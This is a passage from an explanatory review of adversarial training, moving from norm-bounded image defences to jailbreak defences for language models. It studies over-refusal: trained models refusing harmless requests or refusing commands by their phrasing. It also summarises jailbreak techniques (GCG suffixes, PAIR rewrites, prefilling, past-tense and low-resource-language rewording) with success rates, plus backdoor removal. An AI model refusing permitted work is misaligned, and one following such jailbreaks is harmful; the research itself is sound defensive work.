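# Why adversarial training against bounded perturbations is only a partial defence, and the case for perturbation-agnostic methods

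## What is adversarial training against bounded perturbations?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to give correct outputs even when someone tampers with its inputs. During training, an algorithm searches for the change to each example that most worsens the model's output, and the model then learns from the changed example. In most research, the search covers only small changes, such as a slight shift in the brightness of each pixel of a photograph. Models trained this way resist small changes much better than ordinary models. Critics have long objected that this is weak evidence that they will resist other kinds of change, such as a rotated photograph or a reworded request.

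Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out early on, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, that real attackers often have no need to be stealthy. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, can crop the picture or re-film a television screen to get past an automated copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it as long as they can watch the fight. A defence against invisible pixel changes does not address such attacks. How far this objection applies depends on what adversarial training is meant to achieve, which is defined quite precisely.

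### Small changes and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. This definition doesn't limit how the input looks, but most research adds a limit by fixing a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of an input that the attacker is assumed to be able to use. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways no human could detect. Attackers with more freedom may make any change that preserves the input's content, or may submit any input that looks unsuspicious. The least restricted attacker may submit any input at all.

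The usual perturbation set is a norm ball, which contains every input within a distance ε of the original. Distance is commonly measured in one of three ways. If a change adds 0.2 to one number and subtracts 0.1 from another, its ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change, 0.2; its ℓ2 size is the straight-line length, about 0.22; and its ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.3. These measures work on anything a model holds as a list of numbers, including embeddings, which represent word pieces, texts or images. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions language-model training that perturbs embeddings instead of the words themselves.

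### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the training problem in the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input with correct label y, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner part maximises the loss over the changes δ in the perturbation set S. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the data. Ordinary training is the special case in which S allows no change to the input.

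Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ ball, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which the loss rises.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in that direction, ignoring how steep the slope is.
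4. Project: wherever a number has drifted more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big)$$

where Π is the projection. The training algorithm then treats the result as if it were an ordinary training example and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. A classic result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but in the experiments the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway.

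On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and 7 steps of 2. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the search can reach the edge of the ball from its centre.

An older method, which needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a digit classifier on such one-step examples, and its error rate under the same attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The improvement came from searching for the worst case. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, because random changes mostly cancel out and seldom produce a hard example. But one step can be too weak a search. Mądry and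 colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

### A worked example

For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might have weights (1, −2) and output "A" when the weighted sum is positive and "B" when it is negative. The input (0.5, 0.1), whose correct label is A, scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

An ℓ∞ bound of 0.2 lets each number change by up to 0.2. The most harmful change lowers the first number, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight, both by the full 0.2. The score falls by 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6, to −0.3, and the answer changes to B. PGD reaches the same point from the original input in three steps of 0.08. The first step moves to (0.42, 0.18), which scores 0.06, and the second to (0.34, 0.26), which scores −0.18. The third overshoots to (0.26, 0.34), and the projection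 moves it back to (0.3, 0.3), the corner of the allowed square, which scores −0.3.

For linear classifiers, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, derives an exact formula for how large a perturbation can be before the answer changes, covering all the common norms. The formula divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞, by the Euclidean length of the weight vector for ℓ2, and by the largest absolute weight for ℓ1. The results here are 0.1, about 0.134 and 0.15 respectively, so the classifier's measured robustness at this point depends on the norm.

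Adversarial training would change the weights, say to (1, −0.5). The score is now 0.45, and an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 can lower it by at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so the answer stays A. But if the two numbers are treated as a picture two pixels wide, flipping it left to right changes the input to (0.1, 0.5). The score is then 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, and the answer is B. The flip changes each pixel by 0.4, twice the ε used in training, so the training objective did not cover it.

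The two-input example also understates how much an attacker can gain from tiny changes. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the harm in the linear case is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so it grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. The same researchers took this as the main reason deep networks are vulnerable too, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found markedly more non-linearity along the attack direction than in random directions. The arithmetic therefore holds for linear models but is at best a partial explanation for deep ones.

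### What robustness at a given ε promises

If training drives the worst-case loss close to zero, then no change in the perturbation set fools the model on typical data, even if it is found by an attack nobody has invented yet. This is a stronger guarantee than a list of defeated attacks, and Mądry and colleagues rightly emphasised it.

In practice, adversarial training gives only partial robustness even inside the ball. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under the strongest PGD attack in the main comparison, so it failed on more than half, even though the perturbations came from the set it had trained on. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, lists a later CIFAR-10 model that keeps 70.69%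 accuracy at the same ε under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but still misclassifies roughly three images in ten.

These percentages are also upper limits, because a search can miss harmful changes that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD was not missing much, but proof requires a certificate, a calculation showing that no point in the ball changes the answer. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue for certificates because they cover attacks that nobody has yet devised, as long as those attacks stay inside the ball.

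Adversarial training optimises only for perturbations inside the ball, so it gives no reason to expect robustness outside it. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply against perturbations just past that value. An attacker can also leave the ball by using a different norm. On a 0–1 pixel scale, the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 lets each value move by about 0.03. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1 can change a single value from 0 to 1, which is about thirty times the ℓ∞ limit. Whether robustness carries over to such changes has to be tested.

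Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits stated for the defence. An attack outside those limits shows instead that the defence may be of limited use in practice. The objection to norm-bounded training rests on attacks of this second kind, so it would be unfair to call the defence broken.

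### Why researchers chose norm balls

Researchers originally bounded perturbations because a change too small for a person to notice cannot change the correct label, so it should not change the model's answer either. Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the ℓ∞ norm in particular on the grounds that ordinary digital images store 256 levels per pixel, so the file format discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, and no sensible classifier should depend on it. Later experiments used limits well above that, where the argument is weaker. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) already described the various norms as proxies for whether a person would notice the change and whether the true class had changed.

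A ball of allowed perturbations is an imperfect proxy for the changes that preserve an image's meaning. A small rotation preserves a photograph's meaning but moves its pixels far outside any small ball. A ball can also be too large. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform grey, so an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 could only mean that the attack was weak.

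Convenience was at least as important a reason for using norm balls. A norm ball is easy to define and check, so two laboratories can test a defence under identical rules and disprove a false claim of robustness. It also suits PGD, which takes small steps along a gradient and returns to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the set. For an ℓ∞ ball, returning only requires clipping each number. No comparably simple operation exists for the set of all images a person would describe in the same way.

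Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define semantic similarity precisely enough to certify. One could train a second model to judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker can then fool both models. They add that norm-ball methods can also handle some larger pixel changes, such as rotations, by bounding the angle. Carlini and colleagues defend norm balls more modestly. They grant that norm robustness does not imply robustness to realistic attackers, but argue that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That seems right for image classifiers, and it makes the norm ball a reasonable minimum test, though passing it is not a sign of safety.

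### What "perturbation-agnostic" can mean

If the problem is that training depends on a chosen perturbation set, the natural remedy is a defence that does not depend on one. Such a defence is called "perturbation-agnostic", but people use the term for claims of very different strength.

A method can be called perturbation-agnostic because it was built without a perturbation set. Input purification, which cleans up an image before the classifier receives it, may qualify, since one can build a purifier from clean images alone. But one can also tune a purifier on attacked images, and a good score on new attacks does not show which was done. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purification method, reaches 70.18% accuracy on photographs of house numbers under ℓ2 attacks that its evaluation classes as unseen, against 63.30% for DiffPure, a well-known earlier purifier. These measured accuracies do not guarantee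 robustness, and Mangal and colleagues stress that purification alone cannot guarantee it.

More often, "agnostic" describes a test in which researchers train a model on some attacks and evaluate it on others. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains image models against ℓ∞ attacks and then evaluates them on 23 perturbation types, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common image corruptions. A model that does well there has generalised beyond its training attacks, which is valuable, but its training still targeted a specific kind of attack, and the 23 test types were also chosen by people. Robey's proposal also keeps a perturbation set, though a more realistic one. It replaces the norm ball with a learned model of natural variation, which can turn a sunny street scene into a snowy one, and then runs the same min-max training over the changes this model can produce.

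The most ambitious reading of robustness to unknown perturbations is a guarantee that holds for any perturbation set. Certificates do not offer this, because each covers only the attacks within one stated ball. No useful classifier could offer it either. A perturbation set may contain anything, including a photograph of a cat as an "altered version" of a photograph of a dog, and a classifier that kept its answer under every such alteration would have to give the same answer to everything. Even if we allowed only sets that leave the correct answer unchanged, any two pictures of dogs could belong to such a set. The guarantee would then require the classifier to be right about every possible picture of a dog, which amounts to perfect accuracy. A theory of robustness to unknown perturbations therefore has to restrict the possible sets or give the learner a way to determine which one applies.

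## What does training on embedding noise achieve in language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This makes adversarial training difficult, because projected gradient descent relies on small changes to numbers, and tokens can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers got around the problem by adding the adversarial changes inside the model, after each token has been converted into a list of numbers. The resulting models are much harder to jailbreak, or get to produce content they normally refuse, even with attacks that weren't used in training. However, they also tend to refuse some harmless requests.

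### Why searching over text is expensive

One common attack appends a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. With 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings. The best-known search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, but it must then run the model on the candidates to test them.

R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks, trains on GCG strings. Even with shortcuts, it needs 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model for each adversarial example. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative that needs ten of each. They report that it reduces the number of passes over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

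Text search has since become more practical. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to write and refine attacks in parallel, then train on the best of 240 attempts. They defend against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack an AI agent. Against a model trained this way with a new loss function, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the previous best defence. Compute is therefore a weaker reason to avoid text search than it was in 2024, though embedding noise still needs far less of it.

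### How continuous adversarial training works

Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, leaves the text alone and alters its embeddings. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. The inner search adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token, so as to make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

$$\delta^{*}=\underset{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

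Here E(x) is the sequence of embeddings and p_θ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The search takes ten gradient steps, with a separate ℓ2 ball around each token. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding. The outer part of training then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^{*})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x_u,y_u)}\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

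The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term preserves the model's usefulness by training it on ordinary conversations (x_u, y_u) without noise. For example, if the noise makes the harmful answer 60% likely and the refusal 20% likely, the first two terms add up to log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If training changes those probabilities to 1% and 90%, the sum falls to about −4.5.

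Without the last term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything. The term that trains the model away from the harmful answer can also decrease without limit, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cut-offs to prevent training from over-optimising either of the first two terms. They also propose a variant called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations because its loss discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour.

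The altered embeddings will rarely match any real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody could type. It isn't obvious that this should help against attacks written in real text. Changing the existing embeddings also can't make the prompt longer, as an attacker does by appending a string.

### Resistance to text attacks

The best argument for training on embedding noise is that it does make models more robust. In the original 2024 experiments, CAT cut the success rate of GCG from 70% to 5% on Gemma, a small Google model, and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with CAPO but left out the noise, robustness did not improve, so the noise itself was responsible. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, so the correlation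 is weaker evidence than it seems.

Newer experiments cover more models and attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) applied CAT to six models. Training took under 17 minutes per model and used eight adversarial examples in each of 60 updates. They attacked each model with GCG and five other methods, including PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in fluent language. The table shows the average success rate over five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and how often a judge preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over those of an older reference model.

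| Model | GCG success, before → after CAT | PAIR success, before → after CAT | Win rate on ordinary questions, before → after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
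| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

CAT lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack, although the training included no adversarial text. The models became considerably more robust to changes outside the norm ball used in training, which a norm-bounded objective gives no reason to expect. This is evidence against the claim that bounded training protects only against bounded changes.

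The averages overstate the defence's strength, because a real attacker can try again. If a request counts as broken when any of the five attempts works, GCG still broke 31% of requests on Vicuna and 41% on Qwen after CAT. All six models are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the large models of late 2026.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, found similar levels of robustness. Their CAT baselines on four models had attack success rates of 6% to 11%, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary CAT averages the loss over all adversarial examples, so many easy examples can outweigh a few hard ones. Zhang and colleagues give high-loss examples more weight, which lowered the average success rate from 7.5% to 3.9% on Zephyr-7B and from 10% to 5.6% on Mistral-7B.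 MixAT, which adds text attacks to the embedding noise, averaged 1.25% on Zephyr without this weighting. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so one request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds the noise deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed it as a defence against failures that developers have not thought of. They split the network into an early part f and a late part g, and perturb what passes between them:

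$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The idea is that hidden layers represent concepts more compactly and abstractly than text or pixels do, so a small perturbation there may trigger a bad behaviour even when nobody knows an input that would. This search is also broader than a search over inputs, because some hidden states can't be reached from any real input. But the perturbation set is still a norm ball, and it's harder to interpret than one in input space. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose ε and that results depend heavily on the layer.

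They tested LAT on new kinds of attack and on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted by poisoning the training data and set off by a particular trigger. The results were best for images. LAT beat ordinary adversarial training on 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on, using an image classifier with noise in the last layer before the final pooling step. It increased the area under the curve of clean accuracy against robustness by 68% more than adversarial training did. For a text classifier with noise in layer 3 of 24, the advantage was about 1%.

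In text-generation experiments with Llama-2-7B, LAT with noise in layer 4 of 32 removed trojans better than embedding noise did on one dataset and worse on another. In some runs, both methods made a trojan more entrenched, as did purely random noise. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so their paper is stronger evidence for the general idea than for any claim about chatbots.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied latent adversarial training (LAT) to jailbreaks and changed the attacker's goal. Their targeted LAT uses noise that makes a specific harmful answer more likely, as in CAT, whereas the noise in the original version only has to make the good answer less likely. They perturbed the embeddings as well as layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer.

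On Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT cut the success rate of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, from 48.8% to 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The training took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without any adversarial changes. In the researchers' Llama-2 experiments, R2D2 took 6,558 times as much as refusal training. However, the researchers could still break the LAT-trained model by hand, by disguising a harmful request as a question about school history.

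The backdoor experiments bear more directly on unforeseen failures. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a secret trigger that switched off safe behaviour, and trained them further without using the triggers. LAT largely removed the backdoor in all five. For one model, a scoring model rated the safety of responses to triggered prompts at −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after targeted LAT. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger, but they did need a rough idea of the harmful behaviour, since the training data contained examples of harmful text.

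### Removing the refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) skip the search entirely in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They start from the refusal feature, a direction in a model's hidden states. They compute it by averaging the hidden states at the last token of many harmful requests and subtracting the same average for harmless requests.

Four quite different jailbreak methods shift hidden states in roughly the opposite direction to the refusal feature, so the later layers process a harmful request as if it were harmless. When Yu and colleagues reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. Their training method, ReFAT, therefore removes the feature at every layer while the model processes some of the harmful requests, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recalculates the feature every four steps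 from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

Yu and colleagues describe this removal as close to the worst possible perturbation. Their evidence is weak, because they compared it with 99 random directions, and random noise is a poor attack. The case for ReFAT depends on its practical performance. The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, with the number of forward and backward passes per training example.

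| Training | What it alters | Passes (forward/backward) | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Plain refusal training | Nothing | 1/1 | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| R2D2 | Text after the request | 2,566/6 | 22.5% | 19.4% |
| CAT | Token embeddings | 11/11 | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| Targeted LAT | Layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 | 11/11 | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| ReFAT | Refusal feature, across layers | 1.5/1 | 13.3% | 11.5% |

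ReFAT gets comparable robustness with little more compute than plain refusal training, and it does best against fluent rewrites. On Mistral-7B, refusal training alone lowered PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 43.4%, and CAT did no better, at 45.7%. Against GCG on the same model, refusal training left the rate at 57.5%, while CAT cut it to 19.9%. But on Llama-3 and Gemma-7B, PAIR succeeded about half as often against CAT as against refusal training. So embedding noise protects quite reliably against strings of odd tokens like GCG's, while its effect on fluent rewrites like PAIR's varies from model to model.

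ReFAT also failed against some GCG strings, some of which made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating the refusal feature from a more varied set of requests. CAT and LAT failed against natural-sounding prompts in a 2026 comparison.

### A theory of why embedding noise helps

Fu and Wang wanted to explain why training on embedding noise that corresponds to no text should protect a model against attacks written as text. Real language models are too complicated for a proof, so they studied a small model that does linear regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N examples, each a vector x with a number y = w·x, followed by a query vector whose y the model must predict. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. The model has an embedding matrix W, which multiplies each x, followed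 by one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the attention used in real language models.

During training, an adversary adds noise of size up to ε to the embedding of every example. At test time, a different adversary changes the original vectors of the last M examples, each by up to ρ. This second adversary stands in for someone who appends a string to a prompt. The proof assumes normally distributed data, particular starting values for the weights, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also replaces the true training loss with an upper bound that has an exact solution. Under these assumptions, the error R under attack satisfies

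$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Because ε appears in the denominator, more noise on the embeddings during training lowers the ceiling on the error from attacks on the inputs. That is the link between the two spaces that Fu and Wang were looking for.

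The bound also favours an embedding matrix that stretches all directions about equally. For instance, with ε = 1 and the attack factor (1 + Mρ²/N²) set aside, singular values of 3 and 1 give (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41. Singular values of 2 and 2 have the same average but give (16 + 16)/(16 + 1), or about 1.9. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT that grows with the spread of the singular values:

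$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

The theorem's bound cannot show that the trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero. According to the proof, the constant at the end of the bound is the average squared size of the correct answer, and the always-zero model's error is half that, whether or not anyone attacks it. If W stays fixed, the formula for the trained model's prediction also shrinks towards zero as ε grows. The chatbot equivalent would be a model that is safe because it refuses everything. The bound also takes W as given, although training changes it, and does not model an attacker who rewrites the whole request in fluent language.

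The new method, ER-CAT, had mixed results compared with CAT. On Vicuna, it raised the win rate on ordinary questions from 36.7% to 65.1%, while the success rate of GCG attacks rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-2, it cut the GCG success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% at nearly the same win rate. On Llama-3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, with little change in robustness.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1, the results changed little, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. We would need a comparison with equal weights to attribute the gains to the theory.

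### Over-refusal and other costs

CAT can greatly reduce a model's win rate, as the first table shows. Mistral's fell from 91% to 16%, and three of the other models lost more than 20 points. Win rates measure the general quality of answers, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss comes from refusals. The results also depend on the settings. With the stricter cut-offs from the original CAT paper, Vicuna's win rate was only 23.6%, though Llama-3.1 did better with them than without.

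Other tests measure refusals directly. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. CAT training on the same underlying model left it answering 97.5%, but on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, CAT reduced the share from 97.5% to 65%. The problem persists in the newest work, where one of Zhang and colleagues' variants cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B to zero, but its score on these harmless requests fell to 65%.

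Models can become moderately robust without over-refusing. Yu and colleagues measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. CAT reduced the share that Mistral-7B answered from 92.4% to 83.6%, while with ReFAT the share was 88.4%, the same as with plain refusal training. On Llama-3-8B, CAT, LAT and ReFAT each changed the share by at most one percentage point. ReFAT's training data included 150 other examples from XSTest, which probably helped it.

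Common benchmarks like MMLU can miss the problem because they usually present questions without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that a model may refuse most requests in chat and still score well on such tests.

They also noticed that both R2D2 and their own models would refuse a command but comply when the same request was phrased as a polite question, whether the request was harmless or harmful. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands.

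## Why do reworded and translated requests still get through?

Training on embedding noise teaches a model to refuse requests close to those in its training data. But people can ask for the same thing in other ways, such as in the past tense or in another language, and these versions can lie far from any training example. In February 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Munich argued that the main problem is a lack of variety in the training requests, and used a second model to generate more. Their method is much better than earlier ones at stopping one kind of natural-sounding attack, but they didn't test it on past-tense or translated requests, so we don't yet know whether it fixes the failures that motivated it.

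### Distance and meaning

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) usually keeps its noise within a fixed distance of the original request's embedding. Embedding distance is an unreliable measure of similarity in meaning, so a reworded or translated request can fall outside the range that training covers.

For example, changing one word of "How can I start a house fire?" gives "How can I prevent a house fire?", which is harmless. "What would make someone's home burn down?" keeps roughly the original meaning but differs in all seven words. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token and that any two different words are a distance of 1 apart. The harmless question is then at a distance of 1 from the original, and the rewording is at √7, or about 2.6. Any ball around the original that contains the rewording also contains the harmless question, so a model that learned to refuse everything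 in the ball would refuse both.

Real embeddings are less uniform than this, and deeper layers represent meaning more directly, but distance is unreliable in those layers too. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, took 100 ordinary questions with ten paraphrases each and recorded the hidden states of Llama-2-13B halfway through the network. The paraphrase that produced the worst answer usually lay farther from the original question than paraphrases of the same question lay from one another, but this distance correlated only weakly with the drop in quality (0.36). The questions were harmless, so the study is about helpfulness, not jailbreaks.

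Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for the most harmful change of a limited size. Fu and Barez then tried the reverse, looking for the largest change that has a limited effect on the model's loss, assuming that a true paraphrase shouldn't make the right answer much less likely. This barely helped on each question's worst paraphrase, where Llama-3-8B's win rate against GPT-4 was 1.99% with the new method, 2.04% with LAT and 1.44% with ordinary fine-tuning.

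### Past-tense requests

One simple rewording turns a harmful request into a question about the past. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests this way, with 20 attempts at each. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and a single attempt was enough for 57% of requests. The rate rose from 0% to 53% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% against Llama-3-8B.

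Past-tense rewording also worked against R2D2, which trains on GCG strings, raising the attack success rate from 23% to 98%. A second judge model put the final figure at 56%, still far above the rate for direct requests. R2D2 trains on text, so this result doesn't directly test embedding noise. But it shows that a model can learn to resist one optimised attack and still be vulnerable to a trivial change of wording.

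Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 74% to 0%, but the model's refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When they made up 2%, the rates were 24% and 6%. So models can learn to handle a rewording, but someone has to think of it first and add it to the training data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

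### Translated requests

The evidence on translation has changed more. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts the early findings. Yong and colleagues bypassed GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text, and Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were more likely in such languages.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older test of this kind on 13 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of requests in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was essentially zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 8.8 percentage points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found a similar spread among open models. Harmful requests in Albanian succeeded 25.8% of the time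 against Olmo-32B, 4% against Llama-70B and 0.3% against Qwen-27B. Translation is therefore no longer a general weakness of language models, though it remains a serious one for some.

Translation can weaken an attack. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, writing a jailbreak in Korean instead of English lowered the average risk score by about 10 points out of 100. For plain requests without jailbreak tactics, the effect shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found a similar pattern across ten languages. Models were safer in high-resource languages than in lower-resource ones when requests were plain, but more vulnerable when requests were adversarial. A likely reason is that jailbreak tactics written for English become less effective when translated.

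When a translated request gets through, the model may still represent it internally as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that hidden states often separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages even when the model rarely refused. Adding a vector computed from high-resource languages restored refusals in Qwen2.5-7B, although lower-resource languages needed a stronger intervention. The vector resembles the refusal feature that Yu and colleagues remove during training. These results suggest that some failures come from a weak link between the model's internal representation of harm and its refusals, which might be repaired without collecting requests in every language.

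### Too few training requests

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for such failures in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They start from the population robust risk, R_pop, which is the worst-case loss of the min-max objective averaged over q, the natural distribution of prompts x and answers ŷ. Nobody can compute this average, so training minimises the empirical robust risk, which averages the same loss over a fixed set of examples.

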